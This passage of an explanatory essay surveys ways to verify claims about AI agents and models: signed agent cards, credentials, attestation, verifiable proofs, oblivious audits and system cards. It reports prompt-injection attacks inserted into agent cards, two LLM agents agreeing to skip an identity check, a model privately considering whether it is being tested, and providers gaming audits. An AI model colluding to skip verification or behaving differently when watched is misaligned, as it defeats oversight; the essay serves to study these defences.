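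In *A2A v1.0*, a developers' guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, Ghumare (2026) writes, "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity". Ghumare's sample code also stores the key on the agent's own site. This is harmless if the client decides separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key, as the guide recommends.

### Keys that arrive with the message

This fault is older than AI agents. It is the same as accepting a forged bank certificate because it matches the key the forger attached. In 2018 Cisco fixed such a flaw in node-jose, an open-source library for checking signed tokens, the short files that websites use to record, for example, that someone has logged in. The library accepted a public key from the token's own header, so an attacker could change a genuine token, insert a new key and sign the result with the matching secret key, and the library would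 approve it.

RFC 8725, a 2020 Internet Engineering Task Force guide to signed tokens, gives the standard advice. If a token names its issuer, the software checking it must confirm that the key belongs to that issuer and reject the token if it doesn't. The guide also warns against blindly following a key address in the header, partly because an attacker could use it to make a server send requests to machines inside its own network. It suggests checking the address against a list of permitted locations. Agent Cards use the same signature format and header fields, so this reasoning applies to them too, although they are not exactly this type of token. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (Lin, 2026) gives similar advice for cards.

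AG2's toolkit has the developer supply a function that receives the key identifier and address from the signature's header and returns the key to use. In AG2's example, the function ignores both and returns a key the developer already has. A client can safely use the identifier, but only to choose among keys it already trusts. Once a developer turns on signature checking, the toolkit also rejects unsigned cards, since otherwise an attacker could avoid the check by deleting the signature.

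A signing key can be insecure even if it comes from the right place. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, which describes the checks in a website-testing product, includes a check for cards signed with an example key from published standards. Those standards also print the private key, so anyone can use it to produce a valid signature.

### When a pointer to your own site is enough

A self-hosted key works much better when the identity being checked is the domain itself. *Web Bot Auth*, a scheme that engineers at Cloudflare and Google have proposed as an internet standard, applies this to crawlers and agents that visit websites. These programs traditionally identified themselves with a line of text that anyone could copy. With Web Bot Auth, the visitor signs each request and adds a header with the domain that hosts its public keys. The signature covers the name of the site being visited and an expiry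 time. OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent this way.

The visitor still chooses the pointer, but if it leads to OpenAI's domain and the signature is valid, the request came from someone who holds the private key matching one of OpenAI's published keys. The website's owner already knows OpenAI's domain, so a fraudster can't pass as OpenAI by pointing to a different one. If the header names a domain the owner has never heard of, the signature shows only that the request came from whoever runs that domain. Sites, or companies such as Cloudflare that filter traffic for them, therefore keep lists of the operators they recognise.

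Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof* describes a related method in which an operator publishes the agent's key in the domain name system, next to the agent's address. A client can then test whether the program at that address holds the key. The documentation states that the test does not authorise any action or describe what the agent can do.

### How many cards are signed

Few agents publish cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains and collected 310 cards. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer services to software developers, where cards seemed more likely. Sixty-five providers served a card, and only ten of those cards passed every structural check. Fifteen of the 65 cards were at an old path where an up-to-date client would not look.

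Lane did not count signatures, and good figures on them are scarce. AgentLair (2026), a company that sells monitoring for agents, recommends adding five things to a card, including a signature and a trust rating based on the agent's observed behaviour. In *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F*, Pico, who developed AgentLair's grading tool, reports running it on 18 public cards. Seventeen got an F, and the exception was AgentLair's own. To the company's credit, Pico disclosed this at the start. But the ranking is still weak evidence, because AgentLair wrote the test, graded the cards and sells the remedy, which gives it an interest in finding other cards inadequate.

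Because signing is optional, a client that requires signatures must reject every unsigned agent, even if its operator is honest. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls A2A's assurance "a baseline rather than a guarantee", because it applies only where agents sign. Some signatures also fail even though nobody has acted dishonestly. Lin admits that a gateway from Lin's company rewrites the addresses in a card but keeps the old signature, which then no longer matches.

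### Checking or replacing the description

A signer you know can still write something false, so Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had language models inspect the cards' text. They inserted attacks into real cards and compared them with harmless versions. The best model caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless cards. A harmless card was therefore about 33 times as likely to pass as a malicious one (98.3% versus 3.0%).

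The result depended heavily on the model. On a separate set of invented cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the attacks. The weakest model passed 74.2% of malicious cards, so even if it passed every harmless card, a harmless card would be only about 1.3 times as likely to pass as a malicious one. These figures also describe attacks that leave some trace in the text, whereas Harbour's sentence about its certification would read the same whether or not it was true.

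*Cartograph* (2026) proposes a tool catalogue whose operator, instead of the publisher, writes and signs the description of each tool. The operator may use the publisher's text as a hint but never copies it word for word. The publisher therefore loses control over how the claim is framed and most opportunities to plant instructions for the reader's model. However, an operator whose only information about a tool is the publisher's text can still repeat a false claim.

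### Credentials from somebody else

Keys fixed in advance work well between companies that already deal with each other, but between strangers, a third party has to vouch for the agent. Most proposals for this combine two existing web standards.

A *decentralised identifier* (DID) is a name that an agent's operator creates without asking a registrar. It points to a public document listing the agent's current keys, often stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain so that no single party can secretly change it. A DID on its own is only the operator's own claim, since anyone can create as many as they like. A *verifiable credential* adds a statement about the agent signed by another party, the *issuer*.

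Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system of this type in *AgentDID*. An agent first asks an issuer to confirm facts about it. The issuer sends test queries to the agent's tools, runs a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and signs the results as credentials. To check these credentials later, another agent sends the first a new random number. The first agent replies with its credentials and signs the reply, including the number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply. The checking agent then looks up the first agent's key, verifies both parties' signatures, and confirms that the credentials are about this agent and have not expired. It also checks that the issuer is on its own list of trusted issuers.

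The paper's sample credential records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tasks for agents, and links to the full report. The issuer signed both the score and the link, so the agent cannot point the link elsewhere. But the sample does not include a hash of the report, so whoever hosts the report could replace it later. The sample does include a hash of the test data, and the digits shown match the start of the hash of an empty file. They are presumably a placeholder, but a client would notice such a hash only by recomputing it.

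The operator can also influence the result to some extent. The issuer chooses benchmarks to suit the field the agent declares, so an operator can declare a field where the agent does well. To confirm which language model the agent uses, the issuer sends a new prompt and checks the answer for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model leaves in its text. A dishonest agent could forward that prompt to the genuine model and use a cheaper one for its customers.

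Xu and colleagues call their design "trustless", which is true in the sense that no central company has to approve each conversation. But their security proof assumes that issuers do their job correctly, and someone still has to decide which issuers belong on the trusted list. Browser makers decide this for web certificates, but no organisation with comparable authority yet does so for agents.

In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which two agents must trust both the shared record that stores the keys and the organisations that issued the credentials. They acknowledge that it "remains unresolved how trustworthy issuers are identified and designated". They suggest adapting the European Union's official lists of trusted issuers, which currently serve people and companies. Governments would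 then decide, by law, which issuers go on the lists.

Their experiment also exposed a more basic problem with letting language models run the whole procedure from written instructions. Over hundreds of trials, most failures were harmless, such as a model misspelling part of a credential and so invalidating its signature. But in one run, an agent failed to prove its identity, the two agents agreed that checking in one direction was enough, and the issuer gave out a credential. The researchers now plan to handle credentials in ordinary code, so that agents cannot agree to skip a step.

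### Two independent audits

The NANDA index, a proposed directory for agents, would let each client set its own standard of proof. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes an index entry of at most 120 bytes that points to a longer file called AgentFacts. Issuers sign the claims in that file, and a client can accept claims only from issuers on its own list or require, say, at least two independent audits.

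Two audits can be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a trustworthy agent always passes and an untrustworthy one has a 10% chance of passing any single audit. If the audits are independent, an untrustworthy agent passes both only 1% of the time. Passing both therefore has a likelihood ratio of 100, which raises the probability that an agent is trustworthy from 50% to 99%.

The operator can weaken this evidence by commissioning many audits and presenting only the passes. An untrustworthy agent that goes through ten such audits has about a 26% chance of passing at least two. If its operator may have chosen the two it presents in this way, the ratio falls to about 3.8 and the probability to 79%. A client can avoid this by choosing the auditors itself or by requiring auditors to publish every result, including failures. Privacy features may make omissions harder to spot. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar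 and Jennings, 2026), a draft since replaced by a newer one, proposed *selective disclosure* for A2A agents, which lets the holder of a signed file reveal only parts of it. There are good reasons to hide commercial details from strangers, but a client that relies on audits would have to insist on seeing the unfavourable ones too.

Independence is hard to check as well. Two auditors may have the same owner, or both may rely on one set of test results from the operator. In the worst case, a fraudster creates both auditors, and their signatures are no better evidence than the fraudster's own claims. The client therefore has to know something about the issuers from another source. Raskar and colleagues suggest that clients could check an issuer's reputation with embedded trust scores, but then the client needs a reason to trust whoever calculates the scores.

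They present the lack of built-in trust anchors as an advantage, because different industries and regions could each run their own "trust zone" and recognise one another's credentials. A hospital and a bank may want different issuers. But a small business without the expertise to choose will probably accept whatever list of issuers comes with its software, as most people do with their browsers. And when zones recognise one another's credentials, the weakest zone's mistakes can affect all the others, much as any of a hundred certificate authorities can issue a certificate for any domain.

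### Reviews and invented reviewers

Evidence can also come from an agent's clients. ERC-8004, "Trustless Agents", a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, sets up three public registries. The first gives each agent an identifier and a link to its description, and the second stores feedback from clients. In the third, an agent's owner can ask a *validator* to check the agent's work, and the validator records the result.

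Anyone can read this feedback, and no company can quietly delete a bad review. But one person can open as many Ethereum accounts as they like and write a review from each. Suppose twenty real customers give an agent an average score of 30 out of 100. If its operator adds a thousand fake reviews of 100, the average rises to 98.6. Requiring proof of payment would help less than it seems, since the operator can pay itself and lose only the transaction fees.

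John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, analysed this *Sybil attack* in 2002. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. ERC-8004 acknowledges the problem. It proposes publishing reviews in a common format and letting clients, or companies that specialise in assessing reviewers, decide which reviewers count. This seems a reasonable division of labour, but the registry supplies only the reviews, so the reader still needs a trust anchor. A purchasing agent might count only reviews from firms its own company has dealt with, but it would often find none.

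A simpler weakness of the validation registry is that the agent's owner chooses the validator. The public record of requests makes it easier to notice an owner who tries several validators, but a favourable result from an unknown validator is worth as little as a favourable review from a stranger.

### Identity, authority and reliability

A client may want to know three things about Harbour's agent: its *identity* (who runs it), its *authority* (what that party, or a customer, has permitted it to do), and its *reliability* (how well it behaves within those limits). Good evidence of one can be worthless as evidence of the others. For example, an employee with a genuine badge may have no right to sign contracts, and an employee with that right may still be careless.

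Evidence of an agent's authority has to come from whoever granted that authority. If an agent offers to spend Acme's money, the useful evidence is a permission signed by Acme, with a limit and an expiry date, which the client can check against a key it knows to be Acme's. The permission gets harder to check when agents pass work to other agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, explain that each handoff should narrow the permission, but they found no deployed standard for verifying a whole chain of handoffs. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, A2A leaves the legal relationship between the organisations outside the protocol.

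Otsuka and colleagues argue that a credential describing what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. That is true, but a license doesn't guarantee what a surgeon or pilot will do either, and past performance can still be good evidence. The greater difficulty is that operators can change an agent overnight, by switching its model or giving it a new tool, while the credential stays the same.

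In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft for banks, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) tie each claim about an agent to one installation, including its model version, tools and access rights, and specify which changes cancel the claim. The claim must also state how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. An agent that can only draft e-mails therefore needs different evidence from one that can send money, even if both use the same model.

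The draft grades the evidence by who produced it. At the lowest level, the bank asserts the claim from its own documents. At the middle level, it tests the agent in its own systems, and at the highest, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. This grading keeps a bank's own assertion from being mistaken for a test result. But at the middle level, the bank still frames the claim, runs the test and holds the evidence.

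There is still a good case for giving agents signed identities. A car's number plate doesn't show how well anyone drives, but it lets the police find the owner after a crash. Alan Chan and colleagues similarly argued in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) for tying agents to people or companies, so that someone can be held responsible when an agent does harm. Many organisations could not easily do this even internally. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared access keys, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which agent did what.

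Accountability can also make agents' claims about themselves more informative, because liars then risk punishment. If Harbour's operator is a registered company with assets, and its signature ties it to the false certification claim, a customer can take the signed document to court. Honest firms benefit too, because they can build a record of good work under a name that others cannot use.

This benefit depends on how much an operator loses by abandoning its identity. An operator who can replace a DID in seconds has little to fear from the old one's bad reputation, and tying the identity to a shell company with no assets is only slightly better. Clients could reasonably treat new identities with suspicion, but that also penalises honest newcomers. Requiring a deposit that the operator loses after proven misconduct is fairer to newcomers who can afford it, provided that someone other than the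 operator holds the money and decides what counts as proof.

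## Proofs and hardware attestation: evidence that can be checked without trusting its source

An agent's credentials are only as trustworthy as the issuer that signed them. Other evidence doesn't need a trustworthy issuer, because the relying party can check it directly. The clearest example is a mathematical proof that a computer can check.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, found by one of its internal AI models. The conjecture is about *polytopes*, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The distance between two corners of a polytope is the number of edges on the shortest route between them, and the polytope's diameter is the largest such distance. A cube's diameter is three. According to the conjecture, some polynomial in the number of sides and the dimension bounds the diameter of every polytope. OpenAI's model constructed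 polytopes whose diameters outgrow every such polynomial. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls running a public online project in 2010 that tried to settle the question and failed.

The preprint disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is 57 pages long, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026). In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Huiberts admitted to not having looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a certificate in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. An AI model told Huiberts that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, so nobody could confirm the result by counting edges.

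### Why it does not matter who wrote the proof

Each step of a Lean proof must follow from definitions, earlier theorems or a few basic assumptions called *axioms*. A small program, the *kernel*, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone can download OpenAI's files and run the kernel on their own computer. OpenAI has an obvious interest in solving famous problems, but that doesn't affect the result of the check. Unless the kernel has a fault, it will reject any supposed proof of a false statement, so the likelihood ratio for a proof that passes is enormous.

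OpenAI's mathematical results without Lean proofs deserve less confidence. In October 2026 the company published a large collection of mathematics, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of it, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, counts 722 papers in the release, of which three, all without Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

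### Does the formal statement match the paper?

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the claim in the accompanying paper. Xena gives an example of a false statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove the false statement. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the advertised one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, Xena found around 38 for which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main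 theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

The same gap appears in OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that no space matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The six papers argue that infinitely many such spaces exist. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, and that OpenAI's release note lists what the formal proof leaves out. The Lean proof also uses a different argument from the lead paper's. Morrison, who helped develop the lead paper's method, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that without a Lean version the paper's argument might be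 nonsense, and invited others to help write one.

The formal statement can also be hard to read. The company Axiom Math has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Around 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The post argues that Axiom's proof is itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This argument has some force, even though it sounds circular. If someone had accidentally left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. The proof is weaker evidence when an author might have deliberately written definitions that make the theorem easy.

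A relying party can protect itself by writing the statement to be proved. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends this for proofs that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated ones. The relying party gives its statement and the other party's proof to a tool called Comparator, which builds the proof in a sealed-off part of the computer, runs the kernel and confirms that the proof's statement matches the relying party's. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, Comparator also rejects axioms that are not on a permitted list, so an author cannot simply add the desired conclusion as an axiom. The proof's author then no longer controls how the claim is framed, but someone who understands the mathematics has to frame it instead.

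### When the kernel was wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unproven claim about whole numbers. The security site Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and an independently written checker, Nanoda, accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem to a bug in the kernel. In the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying that Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance and that they released a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

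The bug worked even against Comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Nanoda had a different bug instead, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Two checkers with unrelated bugs protect well against accidents, but less well against an attacker who can study both. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects AI models to keep finding such bugs.

The kernel can therefore fail as a trust anchor, but the failure is unusually easy to repair. Its code is public, so outsiders could find the fault, and anyone can rerun old proofs on the corrected version. Wirecard's auditor had no comparable way to recheck years of letters from a trustee.

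After Anthropic published a Lean proof in December 2026 settling the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, a small website called Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from the released files. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three separate checkers accepted the proof. The site also confirmed that the formal statement concerned Hilbert spaces, the case that was still open, and not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples. Readers can repeat the test themselves, so they don't have to trust the site.

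Checking a proof sometimes takes a very large computer. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines. The author's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it. A dishonest lender could have set up the machine to report success whatever the code contained. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but a proof checker can't be used to verify what software is running on a computer that somebody else controls.

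### How hardware attestation works

*Attestation* is meant to answer that question with a signed statement from the computer's processor. Suppose a hospital wants to send patients' notes to an AI company. The company promises that its server runs a published program that deletes the notes after use.

1. As the server loads the program, the processor computes its hash, called a *measurement*. The program then runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.
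2. To rule out an old answer, the hospital sends a fresh random number. The processor signs the number together with the measurement, using a key built into the chip or derived from a secret inside it.
3. The chip's maker provides a certificate confirming that the key belongs to one of its genuine chips.
4. Someone checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the hash of the program that the company promised to run.

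RFC 9334, a guide that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, gives names to the parties involved. The hospital is the relying party. The others could each undermine the check in a different way:

| Role | In the example | What it could do if dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The AI company's server | Refuse to answer, but not falsify the measurement while the chip's protections hold |
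| Endorser | The chip's maker | Certify a key that is not inside a genuine chip |
| Reference value provider | Whoever says what the measurement should be | Supply the hash of a program that keeps the notes |
| Verifier | Whoever judges the evidence | Approve any server |

The AI company owns the server, so the hospital should make sure that the company does not also act as verifier or supply the expected measurement without an independent check. The guide allows two ways of delivering the verdict. In the *background-check model*, the hospital receives the server's evidence and forwards it to a verifier. In the *passport model*, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, then forwards the signed verdict to the hospital. The server can safely deliver its own verdict, as a traveller carries her own passport, because the hospital knows the verifier's key and decides whose verdicts to accept.

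A successful attestation shows which program the server loaded, but not whether the program is safe. A program that sends every patient's notes to a stranger can produce a valid attestation. The hospital therefore needs someone to read the source code and confirm that building it gives the expected hash. Even then, an attacker might exploit a flaw in the program after it has started, without changing the measurement.

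### Attacks on the chips' keys

Hardware attestation depends on the signing key inside the chip. In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of widely used Intel and AMD processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the connection between processor and memory. In some of the attacks, the researchers recovered attestation keys. Anyone with such a key can falsely attest that an approved program is running in a protected environment, and the chip maker's certificate will make the statement look genuine.

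Intel and AMD replied that their chips were not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable if you rent a server from a large cloud company and mainly fear other customers or remote hackers, but it is serious if the party you are checking keeps the server in its own building. An AI company that attests to its own conduct on its own machines has the physical access these attacks require and a motive to carry them out.

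A chip's maker can revoke a stolen key only after it learns of the theft, as DigiNotar had to discover its false certificates before it could revoke them. It is safer to have a third party house the machines, or to let inspectors seal them and check for tampering. The relying party must then trust the host or the inspectors as well as the chip's maker.

### Tying an agent's output to its configuration

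Attestation could help with a problem that Agent Cards don't solve. Even if the card is signed, the company running the agent could swap the model, change the inputs or write the answers by hand. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

The VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) framework treats the company running the agent, called the *host*, as the party most likely to cheat. Each agent has a document that lists the parts of its configuration, such as its model and tools, and the type of proof required for each part. The client receives the proofs with each output and checks that they match the document.

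Many agents send requests to a model provider instead of running their own language model, so the main thing to prove is that a reply came from that provider. Grigor and colleagues recommend *web proofs* for this. In a common design, the host and an outside *notary* each hold part of the secret for the encrypted connection to the provider. The host can't invent a reply without the notary's part, and the notary can't read the conversation. The notary then signs a record of the exchange, in which the host can redact its passwords and other secrets.

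Grigor and colleagues measured an overhead typically less than three times what a direct request requires. For public information such as share prices, which needs less secrecy, a small attested program can fetch the data with less overhead. The researchers combined the two methods in a trading agent that produces proofs for each decision.

VET's soundness depends on the outside services behaving as described and not colluding with the host. A web proof shows that a reply came from the provider's server, which the notary or client identifies with an ordinary web certificate. If the provider quietly substitutes a cheaper model, the proof will still be valid.

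The host can also suppress outputs, as Grigor and colleagues acknowledge. A dishonest host could run ten copies of the trading agent and show investors only the one that made money, with a valid proof for every trade. Fixing the number of copies and the decision schedule in advance would make omissions easier to spot. For now, the framework authenticates only what the host chooses to deliver, and they describe full independence from the host as future work.

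### Safety benchmarks with verifiable scores

When a developer reports that its model scored 92% on a safety benchmark, outsiders usually can't check the score because the developer won't release the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The benchmark's owner may not want to release the questions either, since developers could train on them.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues proposed that the developer and the auditor load the weights and the questions into a trusted execution environment that neither can look inside. A program inside runs the test and signs the score together with hashes that identify the model and the benchmark. The researchers built a prototype and used it to run typical benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

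Attested hardware can be fast. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that turning on the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7% in most cases. But a benchmark score attested this way is sound only if the chip's key remains secret, and a developer running the benchmark in its own data centre could attack the chip.

A *zero-knowledge proof* does not rely on the chip. It lets someone prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. Tobin South and colleagues applied this to benchmarks in 2024. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. Then the developer runs the model on public questions and produces a proof that a model with those weights gave the answers.

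The developer can't simply make up the proof, because the method turns the computation into equations between polynomials, and a false answer makes at least one equation fail. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If you compare them at one point chosen at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, your chance of missing the difference is less than one in 10³². One random test is enough, provided the developer can't choose the point. The software usually derives the point from a hash of everything the developer has already committed to, so changing the answers also changes the point.

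With a cryptographic proof, the soundness of the score depends on the cryptography and on correct software for translating the model into equations. Some proof systems also require that whoever set them up destroyed certain secret numbers. These are much better things to rely on than a chip in the developer's own building, but producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, a benchmark of 1,000 questions needing one run each would take about ten days, and models that write long answers need many runs per question. Checking the finished proofs is quick, so the developer does nearly all the computation.

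### Audits that hide the questions

An outside auditor can instead send questions to a company's model and examine the answers, but the company may recognise the auditor and answer differently than it would for a customer. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public ad library. Meta ran the same searches and deleted the ads they found in Japan, which made its advertising look cleaner than it was. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to motivate a method for hiding an auditor's questions.

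They consider a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, for example on loans, and an auditor who compares approval rates between two groups. The audit fails if the difference, or *gap*, is larger than some tolerance. A company that knows the questions can cheat very cheaply. The number of answers it must change is at least

(true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

With 400 questions divided equally between the groups, hiding an excess of 0.01 takes only 0.01 × 200 = 2 changed answers.

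In an *oblivious* audit, the company has to answer many more questions than will count, without knowing which ones will. It sends the auditor a short digest that commits it to all its answers. The auditor then uses *private information retrieval* to collect the chosen ones. Each request is in effect an encrypted list with a 1 beside the wanted answer and a 0 beside every other. The company's computer combines this list with its answers without decrypting it, and returns a result that only the auditor can read. The company never learns which answers it handed over, and the auditor can use the digest to detect any later change.

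A rough calculation shows how this makes cheating harder. Suppose the company must answer 4,000 questions, of which the auditor will use a random 400, with both sets split equally between the groups. The tolerance is 0.10, the true gap is 0.11 and the model approves about half of all applicants. The gap in the auditor's sample will typically differ by about 0.05 from the gap in the full set, purely by chance. To be 95% sure of passing, the company must therefore bring the gap in the full set down to about 0.02. That takes about 180 changed answers, of which about 18 will fall among the auditor's 400, instead of 2.

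The auditor catches these changes with check questions whose true answers it already knows from another source, such as the company's public service. If *m* of the *n* audited answers are false and the auditor includes *k* check questions, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)*ᵏ*

where *q* is the probability that the company fails to recognise a check question. With 20 check questions and *q* = 1, the auditor detects 2 false answers in 400 about 10% of the time, and 18 about 60% of the time.

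Godinot and colleagues report negligible overhead compared with zero-knowledge methods. The company does not have to modify its model, but it does have to answer more questions, ten times as many in the example. The guarantee depends on the encryption and on the check questions. If the company can recognise all the check questions, *q* is zero and the company can safely falsify its other answers.

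Access to a model's inner workings can also help catch false answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small models and simulated a developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access was decisive for detecting these substitutions, and the model's early layers helped most, presumably because they preserve the most detail about the input. But companies resist giving this access because it can expose trade secrets. An oblivious audit needs only the model's answers, so it may be easier for a regulator to impose.

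### The right test on the right model

VET, verifiable benchmarks and oblivious audits can all provide evidence that a stated procedure was applied to a stated system, but they can't show that it was the right procedure. A developer could pick a benchmark on which its model does well and give a sound zero-knowledge proof of the score. The developer could also publish only the best of ten attested results, unless a public log, like those for certificates, recorded every planned run before anyone knew the score.

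The tested model may also differ from the one customers use. The signed score contains a hash of the tested weights, but the developer could put different weights on its public servers the next day. To rule this out, the public service has to attest to the same hash when customers use it. With attested hardware, this might slow the service by a few per cent. Zero-knowledge proofs would be impractical for a chatbot because they take 15 minutes a run. An oblivious audit partly guards against swapped weights if the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and gets the answers to its check questions through the public service.

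Matching weights are not enough to show that a deployed system behaves like the one that was tested, because a model's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, its tools and any filters on its answers. If a developer runs a safety test with a filter on and then switches it off for customers, the hash of the weights stays the same, so the attestation has to cover the filter too.

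## Model cards and system cards: the developer's account of its own model

AI developers seldom offer cryptographic proofs about their models. Instead, they publish a written account called a *model card* or *system card*. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a page or two on what a model was for, how its makers had tested it and whether it worked equally well for different groups of people. One of their sample cards described a program that detects smiles in photographs. They recognised that a card can be no more reliable than the people who write it.

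Cards have since grown much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company shared only with selected partners, runs to more than 240 pages. It covers whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, how well it breaks into computer systems, whether it deceives its users and how it scores on standard benchmarks. It also includes an assessment by a clinical psychiatrist. Anthropic framed the claims, ran many of the tests itself, chose which outside groups, including government bodies, could run others, and published the results.

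### Three kinds of claim

How far a reader can check a card depends on the access that each claim requires.

Anyone can test a *public-access claim* by using the product. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. The questions are public and the model is on general sale, so a sceptic can ask it the same questions.

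Outsiders can check a *private-access claim* only with something the developer does not sell. In about 29% of transcripts from their main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic's researchers found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. An outside team could repeat that work only if Anthropic gave it access to the model's internals. Most outsiders could not check the model's ordinary benchmark scores either, because Anthropic never put it on general sale.

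A *developer-only claim* is about what happened inside the company, especially how it trained the model. The evidence is in the company's code and records, and outsiders may never find it by using the finished model.

Facts that only the developer knows can undermine claims that outsiders seem able to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that, of the puzzles in the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1, the company had trained the model only on those in the public training set. A correction dated 24 November 2025 said that it had used puzzles from both the public training set and the public test set. Anthropic also replaced a chart of public test scores with scores on puzzles it had not used in training. An outsider who reran the public test would probably have got much the same score as the first chart showed and wrongly concluded that the chart was sound.

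### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to *Results*, a table kept by ARC Prize, which makes the test. The same model scored 70.3% with different software around it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize on both figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human. A model plays through a *harness*, software that passes it each position and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about the previous version of the model, describes two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes.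 The other uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long games to fit in its memory. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the other. At the "low" reasoning-effort setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

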